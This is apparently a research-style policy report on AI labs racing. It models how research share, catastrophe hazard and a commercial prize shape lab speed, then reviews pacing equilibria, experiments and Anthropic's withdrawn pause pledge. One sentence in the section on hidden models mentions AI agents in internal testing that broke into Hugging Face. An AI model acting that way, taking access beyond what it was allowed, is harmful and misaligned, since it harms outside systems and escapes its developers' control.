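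In the model, halving the research share from 50% to 25% delays a lab by only about four months. The delay is short because computing power doubles every six months, so a slower lab does its later research with more of it, and because research has diminishing returns. A lab needs four times the computing power to go twice as fast.

The danger is a catastrophic failure or loss of control over AI. The model treats the chance of this happening in a given month as a hazard. The monthly hazards over the period add up to a cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). When all three labs race, H is 1.39 and the probability is 75%.

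Part of the hazard comes from having a capable model in use and grows with every month. The rest comes from training stronger models whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety knowledge reduces both, and a year of safety research at the usual rate cuts all later hazard to about 36% of what it would have been. A lab that slows down therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends more months exposed at that level. With the numbers in the main calculation, the extra knowledge lowers the hazard more than the extra months raise it. Each lab contributes a third of the industry's hazard, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

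If there is no catastrophe, every lab is worth B, and one of them also wins a commercial prize, Π, for leading the market. The prize is three times B, or half of the industry's total value. Each month that a lab arrives ahead of a rival multiplies its odds of beating that rival to the prize by e^κ, where κ is 0.075. A lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three are level.

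Putting these together, each lab tries to maximise

e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B)

Here H is the hazard from the whole industry, T is the month in which the lab finishes, and p is its chance of winning the prize. The first term is the chance that no catastrophe happens. The second is a discount for waiting, at a rate r of 0.25% a month, and the third is the lab's expected worth.

### When a lab accepts another month of delay

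Let V, the value of a month, be the amount by which the industry's cumulative hazard falls if every lab takes one month longer. If only one of three labs takes the extra month, the hazard falls by V/3. The other two labs are also safer, but the lab that waits doesn't count their benefit.

Waiting alone costs the lab 0.25% in discounting. It also hurts the lab's chance of the prize. Starting level with its rivals, the lab loses about 1.7 percentage points of its one-in-three chance for each month of delay. The prize is worth one and a half times what the lab expects to be worth in total (3B against 2B), so this loss comes to 2.5% of the lab's value. For N labs, with π as the prize's share of the industry's total value, the general expression is κ(N−1)π/N. The lab accepts another month if

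V/N ≥ r + κ(N−1)π/N

or, after multiplying both sides by N,

V ≥ Nr + κ(N−1)π

With three labs, the right-hand side is 0.25 + 0.50 + 7.5, or about 8.3% a month. The 0.25 is ordinary discounting, the 0.50 comes from the lab ignoring the benefit to the other two, and the 7.5 comes from the contest for the prize.

Under a common rule, all the labs wait together, so no lab's odds change and the whole reduction in hazard counts. The condition for waiting is then V ≥ r, where r is 0.25% a month. A racing lab needs a safety benefit 33 times as large before it will wait.

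V is higher when labs put a larger share of their computing power into research, so they slow down until V falls to the level they require. Racing labs reach that level when research gets 50% of their computing power. Under the common rule that is best for the labs' joint profits, they keep slowing until research gets 0.06%.

| Situation, with three labs | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
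|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Racing, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A share of 0.06% is close to a halt, and it is hard to imagine a government keeping that up for almost six years. The version with a 12-month limit is a more realistic standard. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American labs stopped. Within that limit, even the best common rule leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

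The model comes closest to representing public-interest directors in the case where each lab counts all the hazard it adds. Gan used this case to separate the causes of the race, not to describe boards, but directors whose job is to protect the public should consider the harm their lab could do to other companies and to everyone else. If all three labs had such directors, the chance of catastrophe in the model would be 33%, even though the labs would still compete for the prize and no rule would bind them. That would be a large improvement, but it would require all three boards to think this way.

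### One lab slows down

To see what one board can do, Gan fixed one lab's research share at a low level and let the other two choose their best response.

| Restrained lab's research share | Each rival's research share | Chance of catastrophe | If all three labs adopted the same share | Part of the common rule's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
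| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

The rivals do slow down, though not by much. A drop from 50% to 35% delays them by only about two months.

The rivals slow down because the restrained lab has nearly dropped out of the contest, which raises each rival's chance of the prize from a third to almost a half. At even odds, a month's lead shifts the chance of winning by about 1.9 points instead of 1.7, which is a reason to go faster. But each rival also expects to be worth more, about 2.5B instead of 2B, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe and the prize is a smaller part of what it has at stake. The net effect is that a month of delay now reduces its prospects by 2.25% instead of 2.5%, and the safety benefit it needs to justify waiting falls from about 8.3% a month to about 7.5%.

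Most of the reduction in risk comes from the restrained lab's own models becoming safer. If the rivals had stayed at 50%, the chance of catastrophe would still have fallen to about 61%, which is about 14 of the 18 percentage points. Only about 4 points come from the lab's influence on others.

An 18-point cut in the chance of a catastrophe would be an enormous achievement for a single company. It is also most of the 28-point cut that a common rule could achieve within a 12-month limit, although that rule delays each lab by a year and the lone lab takes more than four years longer. In the model, one lab's restraint is weak compared with a strict common rule, but it still lowers the risk.

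How much the restrained lab loses depends heavily on how far it cuts its research. By the model's formulas, a cut to 0.06% reduces its chance of the prize from 33% to about 1%, and its expected value by roughly a fifth. Each rival's expected value more than doubles, because the world is safer and there is one less competitor. Every lab would therefore prefer that one of the others slow down. If the lab cuts research only to 10%, it keeps about a 19% chance of the prize and loses just 1 or 2% of its expected value, since what it still owns is less likely to be destroyed in a catastrophe. The industry's risk still falls by 7 points. If these numbers are even roughly right, a board could do a fair amount of good without coming close to ruining the company's prospects.

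### When rivals speed up instead

When one lab slows down slightly, its rivals' response depends on Π/B, the size of the prize relative to the value each lab has anyway. They slow down too if Π/B is greater than N(N−2), where N is the number of labs, and speed up if it is smaller. With three labs the threshold is 3, which is also the value of Π/B in the main calculation, so rivals there don't respond to a slight cut by one lab. The threshold is 8 with four labs and 15 with five, so rivals are more likely to speed up in response to a careful lab when the race has more labs. If one of three labs nearly drops out, the threshold falls from 3 to about 1.

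With a smaller prize, rivals speed up because they have little extra to lose. A competitor's withdrawal mainly brings their odds of winning closer to even, where being a month earlier matters most.

Faster research by the rivals would not by itself cancel the benefit of a large cut. Safety research takes 5% of computing power, so capability research can never exceed 95%. Suppose both rivals immediately raised their capability research to 95% when the third lab cut its own to 0.06%. The chance of catastrophe would be about 68%, still below the original 75%. If the third lab cut only to 10%, the chance would be about 74.5%, almost no improvement. A small cut is more likely to backfire because it removes little of the lab's own hazard to offset whatever its rivals add.

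### More labs, or less danger

In reality, more than three labs are racing, since Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies also train very capable AI systems. In the model, adding labs makes everyone race harder, because each lab has more rivals to take the prize from and takes a smaller share of the hazard into account. With two labs, each would put 11% of its computing power into research, and the risk of catastrophe would be 53%. With four or five, each would put in the maximum of 95%, and the risk would be 81%.

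These figures assume that, at a given research share, the industry's total hazard is the same however many labs there are. If each new lab adds its own hazard instead, each lab may do less research, but total risk still rises in every case calculated as the number of labs grows from one to five. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) assumes instead that the industry has a fixed pool of resources to spend on speed or safety, and it also finds that splitting the industry among more firms moves resources toward speed.

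Each board also matters less when there are more labs. By the same formulas, if one of four labs cut its research to 0.06%, risk would fall from 81% to about 72%. With five labs, it would fall to about 74%. The lone lab then reduces risk by around a tenth as much as a common rule would, instead of 27% as much, because it has a smaller share of the hazard to remove and its rivals are already going as fast as they can.

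Many people would consider 75% far too high an estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Gan also ran the calculation with a cautious lower figure of 25%. Racing labs then wait only if the safety benefit is at least 1.7% a month, about seven times the minimum under a common rule, and the common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%. If one lab adopted the common rule's research share and its rivals carried on unchanged, the risk would fall by 6.5 points to about 18.5%, roughly 30% of the reduction under the common rule. So restraint brings a smaller benefit when AI is less dangerous, but one lab acting alone still achieves about the same share of it.

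Surveys of AI researchers give even lower median estimates, 5 to 10%, though their questions are not specifically about a full-speed takeoff. At estimates below about 12%, the contest cannot explain a 50% research share in the model, because ordinary impatience for profit would already push labs past 50%.

### Where the numbers come from

Four of the main inputs come from one worked example by the AI Futures Project: the 18-month takeoff, the 75% risk, the three companies and a 40% risk under strict regulation. The project offered them "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about how fast AI would progress and how hard it would be to align.

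Gan also assumed the strength of the contest, κ, choosing a value that makes racing labs put half their computing power into research. If a head start mattered half as much, the labs would devote 8% to research and the risk would be 49%. If it mattered twice as much, the share devoted to research would reach its ceiling. The model therefore cannot be used to estimate how intense the race is. It can show that, at the higher levels of risk, discounting and indifference to other labs' losses would not be enough to make labs race this hard, and that something like the prize must also motivate them.

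A faster takeoff makes matters worse. If κ stays the same and the takeoff lasts 9 or 12 months at full speed, all three labs race at the ceiling. If it lasts 36 months, they put 33% into research.

The value of delay depends above all on whether safety research works. A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), points out that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. The calculation infers a figure from the 40% estimate by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff would achieve that result. If safety research taught labs nothing, waiting would only prolong their exposure to dangerous models, and neither a racing lab nor a common rule would slow development. Better safety research wouldn't end the race either. If it were 25% more productive, racing labs would raise their research share from 50% to 61% and lose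 part of the benefit.

Labs give back some of the gain from extra safety effort too. When every lab must spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, racing labs put all the rest into capability research and leave nothing for customers. Risk falls to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limits speed. (For this reason Gan expects the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls but not speed, to leave the race running.)

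### What the model leaves out

The model understates the disadvantages of restraint because it omits some of them. The restrained lab keeps its basic value, B, even if it finishes four years after everyone else, although it would lose customers by then. The model also leaves out the loss of influence that the case against unilateral restraint relies on. It assumes all labs are equally dangerous at a given research share, so in the model it makes no difference who leads.

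Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* warned that a slowdown might let the least cautious developers catch up. In the model, after one lab cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two labs' cumulative hazard would have to rise by about two thirds to return the industry to a 75% risk. After a cut to 10%, a rise of a little over a quarter would be enough. Neither rise is impossible, but the argument that restraint backfires depends on an effect of about that size.

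Other omissions make restraint look worse than it is. In the calculation, the restrained lab gives its spare computing power to customers. A board that slowed research for safety's sake would presumably put some of that power into safety work, and could share the results with rivals. The forum post *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* argues that a public pause would also put pressure on other labs and governments to act. The formulas here leave out that pressure.

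The calculation also assumes that the three labs learn nothing from one another. Another companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), relaxes this assumption for two countries, a leader and a follower. The follower starts six months behind and initially gets about 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less to copy as it gets closer. A leading lab that pauses might slow its imitators in the same way.

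But the timing of a slowdown matters. In the two-country version, capping monthly risk at the leader's own labs, or requiring them to do research with older models, makes the leader safer but the world less safe. Both rules slow the leader mainly toward the end, when the follower can catch up at a high and dangerous level of capability. Minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety spread the delay more evenly and do not have this effect. The result concerns countries, but it should worry a board that plans to race now and slow down at the last moment.

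The most restrictive assumption is that each lab chooses one research share and keeps it throughout. A lab in this model cannot pause for three months and start again if its rivals don't follow, or promise to slow only if they do. Under this assumption, labs won't keep a voluntary promise to go slowly, because at the common rule's pace each gains by speeding up again. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a similar distinction in practice. It commits Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators unilaterally, but leaves limits on the speed of progress to coordination among companies. Real labs can watch one another and change course, though, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that profit-seeking firms able to do so will sometimes hold back together without any rule.

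## When one lab's restraint leads rivals to slow

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. One firm's restraint can lead the other to slow down, as long as a disaster is likely enough and would ruin both. Neither firm in the model cares about the public, so it is about the best theoretical case against sceptics who assume that rivals will not slow down when one lab does. In Gan's calculation, however, rivals hardly slow down at all.

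### Two firms and a safety threshold

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (as fast as possible), and its capability grows accordingly. A safety threshold, which stands for the level of AI that safety research and public institutions can cope with at the time, rises at a fixed speed, g, which is less than 1. As long as both firms stay at or below the threshold, there is no risk of disaster. If either goes above it, a disaster may happen at any moment, and it would end both firms' profits for good. Even if that firm then pauses, the danger lasts until the threshold catches up, because the overly capable model already exists.

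In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profits are proportional to e^(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and β how much it loses from its rival's. They assume that α is larger than β, so both firms earn more if they advance together.

They focus on two plans. Under the racing plan, a firm develops at full speed whatever happens. Under the pacing plan, two firms that are level race up to the threshold and then move with it at speed g. If they are slightly above it, both stop and wait. A firm that has fallen behind goes at full speed until it catches up, while the leader decides whether and when to wait for it.

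Two firms' plans form an equilibrium if neither firm could do better by changing its plan while the other keeps its own. This is a sensible test for restraint between rivals when no court will enforce that restraint.

### What each firm earns

The numbers in this example are invented. Safety advances at half the firms' top speed (g = 0.5). A year of full-speed progress raises a firm's own profits by about 10% (α = 0.10) and cuts its rival's by about 6% (β = 0.06). Firms discount future profits at 8% a year (r = 0.08). Above the threshold, disaster has a constant hazard rate of λ per year.

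If both firms pace, their profits grow by g(α − β), or 2% a year, and they run no risk. If both race, their profits grow by α − β, or 4% a year, until a disaster ends them. For firms that start level on the threshold, each is worth the following multiple of its current annual profit:

pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

racing: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

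which here is 0.5 × 0.04, or 2% a year. Racing adds two percentage points of growth, so it stops being worthwhile once it also adds two points of risk.

Two firms may both be better off pacing and still not do it, because each controls only its own speed. At a hazard of 3%, pacing together is worth 16.7 to each firm and racing together 14.3. But racing is worth 25 to a firm whose rival keeps to the safe pace no matter what, because the racing firm's lead grows every year. A board that promised to go slowly regardless of what anyone else did would therefore give its rival a reason to race.

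Pacing becomes an equilibrium when each firm holds back only as long as its rival does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can always see each other's capabilities, so when one speeds up, its rival does the same at once. The firm that broke away gets no head start, and its payoff is 14.3 instead of 16.7. The threat to speed up is believable because, at this level of hazard, racing is the best reply to a rival that races.

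Unfortunately, that also means racing remains an equilibrium. If a firm is level with a rival that is going to race anyway, slowing down does nothing for safety, because the danger depends only on the more capable of the two. A leader can reduce the danger by slowing down, but each year at the safe pace costs it (1 − g)α, or about 5% of its later profits. In return, it avoids a hazard of λ, so against a rival that never slows, this is worth doing only if λ is above 5%.

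| Hazard above the threshold | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Which plans are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 20.0 | 16.7 | Only racing |
| 3% a year | 14.3 | 16.7 | Racing and pacing |
| 6% a year | 10.0 | 16.7 | Only pacing |

So the sceptics' assumption is right at low risk and wrong at high risk. Between those, from 2% to 5% here, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. One lab's decision to slow down may, but won't necessarily, change those expectations.

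### Other things the firms need

Firms must also be close enough to the threshold. With a 3% hazard, the formulas imply that two evenly matched firms above it would stop and wait only if safety could catch up within about three and a half years. If it would take longer, both would rather race and accept the risk. This is a concern for a board that thinks it may want to slow down later, because the wait grows as the labs get further ahead of safety.

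Faster safety research helps. If safety advanced at three quarters of top speed instead of half, the two cutoffs would fall from 2% and 5% to 1% and 2.5%. Firms in the model can't influence that speed, but real labs can by funding safety work and sharing the results. Patience also helps if the hazard rises as the gap between capability and safety widens, because the worst dangers then come late in a race.

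Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms count a disaster only as lost profit. They note that firms that also counted some of the harm to society would find pacing easier to sustain. This is encouraging for labs with public-interest directors, although a rival whose board counts only the company's own losses might still race.

However, firms that cooperate for profit will not always stay at the safe pace. Under some conditions, firms that track the whole history of play can both earn more by taking turns pushing past the threshold than by staying at the safe pace.

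The model has only two firms, and they agree about how dangerous AI is, whereas real labs disagree. In the example, a chief executive who puts the hazard at 1% will race while one who puts it at 6% holds back, and no amount of observation will settle their disagreement before a disaster happens. There are also more than two labs, so any arrangement needs all the labs near the front to watch one another.

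### Hidden models

Labs can see what their rivals have released but know much less about what those rivals are using internally. Fudenberg and Koh add this to the model by assuming that rivals see a new capability only after a fixed delay, when the firm deploys it. A firm that secretly goes to full speed can then build a lead before its rival responds. The rival will race once it finds out, but by then the lead is permanent.

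The higher the hazard, the more delay the firms can tolerate in discovering hidden work. Using the numbers above, the paper's formula implies that at a hazard of 2.1%, pacing survives only if hidden work is discovered within about seven months. The limit rises to almost three years at 2.5% and about six years at 3%. Secrecy therefore does the most damage when the case for pacing is already marginal. Below 2% no amount of openness helps, and above 5% pacing can survive any delay.

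This version assumes that a model poses no danger until the firm deploys it, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in internal testing.

It also seems to conflict with the finding in *Racing to the Precipice* that better information about rivals usually raises the risk. But in that paper's model, each team chooses its safety level only once, so a team that learns it is barely ahead can respond only by cutting corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use what they learn to respond when a rival speeds up and to reward it for restraint. Information about rivals probably helps only when labs can still change course in response.

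Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from revealing internal progress before deployment, for example by letting an evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, follow their research from inside. A board can order this without waiting for anyone. The evaluator could confirm how capable the lab's strongest internal model is, when the next large training run will start and how much computing power it will use. Rivals would learn how fast the lab was moving without learning how it did the work. Timing matters more than thoroughness, because even an excellent report, if it came a year late, would let a lab race unseen for that year.

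### A race with a finish line

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms compete indefinitely and none ever wins outright. But a lab that expects to win something decisive soon may not worry much about the threat that a rival will speed up later.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race that does have an end. In its evolutionary model, a population of imaginary developers races in pairs, and developers tend to copy whoever earns more. Some always take safety precautions, some never do, and others start out safe and then do whatever their opponent did in the previous round. Developers who skip precautions move s times as fast, but they lose everything with probability p.

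When the final prize is near and far larger than the earnings along the way, two safe developers each expect half of it. Two unsafe ones finish s times sooner but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − p. Safety is therefore better for both if (1 − p)s is less than 1, which is to say

p > 1 − 1/s

For safe behaviour to spread by imitation, it also has to do well against unsafe opponents, who beat it to the prize. This needs a higher risk:

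p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If skipping precautions makes a developer one and a half times as fast, the two limits are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers become safe by themselves, so rules are unnecessary. Below 33%, skipping precautions makes developers better off on average, and a safety rule would only reduce their earnings. Between the two, regulation helps, because everyone would do better if all were safe, yet unsafe behaviour takes over. With more than two teams, the middle range grows and the top range disappears.

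Including developers who copy their opponents does not change either limit. In a short race, one safe lab that rewards safety in others makes no difference, because an unsafe rival takes the prize before the reward matters. When the prize is distant, safe and copying developers come to dominate, because they have many rounds to benefit from each other's good behaviour. So the hope that restraint will spread depends on AI development being a long competition, without a moment when somebody wins.

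Han and colleagues also found that in long races regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking. That advice deserves little weight here, because they define social welfare as the developers' average earnings. They considered disasters that hurt other developers in the race, but did not count the public's losses.

### How people play it

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a race of this kind on people recruited online. They paired participants and asked each to run a company. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. After the fifth round, the game had a 20% chance of ending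 each round. When it ended, whoever was ahead got 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

A winner might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The main analysis covered 338 people in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 decisions from the second round onward.

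People took a lot of risk, choosing Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10% and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Over a game of average length, two players in the 90% group who always chose Unsafe could expect about 7 units each, compared with 59 if both always chose Safe.

The researchers had predicted in advance that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, and that a separate test of each person's appetite for risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction held up. The results about rivals come from analyses the researchers chose afterwards, so they are better treated as hypotheses to test.

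The clearest of these is that people matched their opponents. In a regression that included the opponent's last move, both players' positions and some personal characteristics, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. Someone otherwise equally likely to choose either move would then have a 70% chance of choosing Unsafe. The ratio was about 1.9 when the researchers also allowed these influences to depend on one another. In the type of regression they had originally planned, which allows for some pairs being generally riskier than others, the ratio fell to about 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent matching may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

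The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker, even though the paper is named after this claim. In the most detailed regression, each additional step a player was ahead was associated with 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe, but only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. When the player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the estimated relationship was reversed. In a simpler regression that didn't separate these cases, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

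The matching result is more useful to a board because it suggests that caution, like recklessness, can spread, which Fudenberg and Koh's pacing requires. But the players were strangers playing for a couple of pounds, and a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. Directors have more time to think and more people warning them that they are about to lose.

### When it is worth going first

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, offer a simple way to think about who should move first. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They describe two companies that can each cooperate, by developing AI responsibly, or defect. If p is a company's estimate of the chance that the other will cooperate, it should cooperate when

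p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

Here *a* is the company's payoff if both companies cooperate, and *b* is its payoff if it cooperates alone. If it defects, it gets *c* when the other cooperates and *d* when neither does. Cooperation becomes more attractive if the company trusts the other more (a higher *p*), if both gain more from cooperating (a higher *a*), or if the company loses less when it cooperates alone (a higher *b*). It also becomes more attractive if a company gains less by defecting while the other cooperates (a lower *c*), or if both do worse when neither cooperates (a lower *d*).

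In the earlier example from Fudenberg and Koh's model, with a 3% hazard, suppose that one firm is on the threshold with a lead worth half a year of full-speed work. Its board could keep to the safe pace for a year, until the rival draws level. If the rival then adopts the safe pace too, the firm is worth 16.2 times its current annual profit. If the rival keeps racing, the firm has to race as well and is worth 14.0 times. Had it raced from the beginning, with the rival racing behind it, it would have been worth 14.3 times. Slowing first therefore pays if the board thinks there is at least a one in eight chance that the rival will follow.

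The exact odds depend on invented inputs, but the gap between a small loss and a larger gain doesn't seem to depend on the particular numbers chosen. The leader would lose little from a trial slowdown because it can end the trial, but it would lose far more from an open-ended promise if the rival took advantage. The calculation works only for a lab with a lead, since slowing down while level with a racing rival leaves the danger unchanged.

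Askell and colleagues think close competition makes cooperation harder, because a small burst of speed is then enough to take first place. They also expect that companies will tend to return trust with more trust, and suspicion with more suspicion. Clear information about a lab's intentions is therefore valuable, and so is some willingness to forgive, because a rival's conduct is often ambiguous. For example, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a lab delayed a model for safety or because the model was not very good.

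Companies in other industries also regulate themselves. The nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, has a better reputation than Responsible Care, a programme run by the American chemical industry. One likely reason is that the institute has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose penalties. Voluntary cooperation may therefore work best when it is backed by a common rule.

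### The race to the top

Anthropic's leaders have long argued that a careful lab can influence its rivals without any agreement, which they call a "race to the top". Dario Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that other companies can adopt safety methods Anthropic publishes, and that they feel pressure to match responsible practices that attract staff, customers or favourable press. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this.

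That mechanism is plausible, and talent is scarce enough for labs to care. But the account comes from Amodei, who heads the company that benefits from it. He gives no figures, and nobody has shown how much the rivals changed. He also concedes that the strategy works better for the leading company, but that being in the lead accelerates the whole field.

The best evidence for the race to the top is the spread of safety frameworks, which are published policies that tie a lab's safeguards to how dangerous its models have become. Anthropic issued the first in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's review of its policy. By early 2026, eleven other companies had frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had built on them, as Williams and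 Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

This is faster and wider than a sceptic would have predicted, but still slow by the standards of AI. *Don't rely on a race to the top*, a critical forum post, points out that Meta took 17 months to publish a framework. The post also distinguishes pressure to be safer from making sure that nobody acts unsafely. Boards should keep this distinction in mind, because one lab that ignores the pressure can be enough to cause a disaster.

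Pressure from governments, as well as competition for staff and customers, pushed companies to publish their frameworks. At a government summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Meta, promised to produce frameworks before the next summit. Meta published its framework in February 2025, just before the deadline. Anthropic's example may have shaped what governments asked for.

Evidence about customers is thinner. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* cites an Axios report that Anthropic rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after it refused demands from the Pentagon. Some customers evidently like a company that stands up for its principles. But refusing a government's demands is different from delaying a product, and nobody seems to have found customers who switched to a lab because it was slower.

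Rivals, then, mainly adopted a safety practice. A company can easily write a framework and revise it, so rivals can readily match one, but a company that slows development loses revenue and perhaps its position. Anthropic had hoped that its capability thresholds would also prompt companies and governments to act together. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz goes through the company's review and notes that the consensus it wanted did not form.

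Still, Astra's delay was partly due to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, one of the policies that followed Anthropic's. If Anthropic's example helped bring about that framework, it also contributed to the delay almost three years later. OpenAI might well have written something similar anyway, so Anthropic can claim only part of the credit.

Companies can copy a rival's weaker safety commitments as easily as its stronger ones. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, Williams and Freund worried that others would use this as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering anything in exchange. Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that voluntary promises at Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI are already weakening under competition. A lab has more to lose by going back on a promise if others imitate it.

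Embedded evaluators may be the most useful practice for rivals to copy next. Amodei reports that Anthropic's have already begun work. Such evaluators do not slow a lab down by themselves. But if every leading lab had them, each could find out within weeks whether the others were slowing down, and a board would have much less reason to fear that its lab was doing so alone.

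## Anthropic's pledge to pause alone, and its withdrawal

Anthropic has twice tried holding back on its own. In 2022 it kept a powerful model off the market, and in September 2023 it publicly pledged to stop training stronger models whenever its safeguards could not keep up. It never had to pause under the pledge, and withdrew it in February 2026, arguing that a careful lab may make the world less safe if it stops while others continue.

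### The model Anthropic held back in 2022

In the summer of 2022 Dario Amodei decided not to release a powerful AI model because of concerns about its risks, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge That Was Supposedly the Whole Point*, a summary of an article from the news site Futurism. The model was an early version of Claude. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and more than a million people signed up within a week. Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy* (2026). By then Microsoft had put a chatbot into its search engine and Google had announced one.

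Anthropic's restraint evidently did not stop OpenAI from starting the chatbot race. But this is weak evidence against restraint in general, because Anthropic does not seem to have publicised its decision at the time. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms slow down when they see a rival slow down, and OpenAI may not have known that Anthropic had held back.

The cost to Anthropic is also hard to judge. It gave up the chance to sell the first popular chatbot, which might have been worth a great deal. Yet by the summer of 2026 it had overtaken OpenAI in annualised revenue, so the delay did not prevent it from competing with the leading AI companies.

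### What would have triggered a pause

Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19, 2023. The policy was based on if-then commitments, as Anthropic (2026) explained when replacing it. If a model passed a certain capability level, Anthropic would need a stricter set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3 was mainly for models that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them later.

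Anthropic based its pledge on these levels, promising to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to meet the matching safety requirements. Mowshowitz quotes this passage from an exchange in which Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, told a critic that the conditions for a pause were very clear. Hubinger added that the security requirements alone could trigger a pause. If Anthropic had a model that needed ASL-3 security and could not protect the weights from theft, it would have to stop, however well the model behaved with customers.

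Anthropic could change the policy without approval from anyone outside the company. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, would propose a change, and the board would approve it. So the directors who might have had to enforce a pause could also abolish the requirement to pause. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a forum post, quotes a company spokesperson who objected to the idea that Anthropic could update the policy at any time, because it had a defined process for updates. In practice, a change could be slow. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, began pressing for it a year before it came out.

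The pledge also had an exception for competitors' actions, which Williams and Freund show became much broader between 2023 and 2024. The 2023 version covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Under the 2024 version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and put serious effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

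### How the policy changed

The pledge did lead Anthropic to build safeguards. To meet ASL-3, it developed classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic activated these protections in May 2025 and reports that the cost to the company was reasonable. It had no proof that its models had crossed the threshold, but it applied the protections because it could no longer rule this out. None of this required a rival's agreement, and the episode is a good example of a lab reducing own-lab risk.

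But Anthropic had begun loosening the policy before it dropped the pledge.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | Introduced the pledge to pause |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Made testing more flexible and less frequent; broadened the exception for competitors |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | Added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes; dropped a promise to define each level's tests in advance |
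| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Withdrew the pledge and rewrote the policy |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Added that Anthropic might still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust powers over outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Redefined the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
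| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Redefined the threshold for automated AI research |

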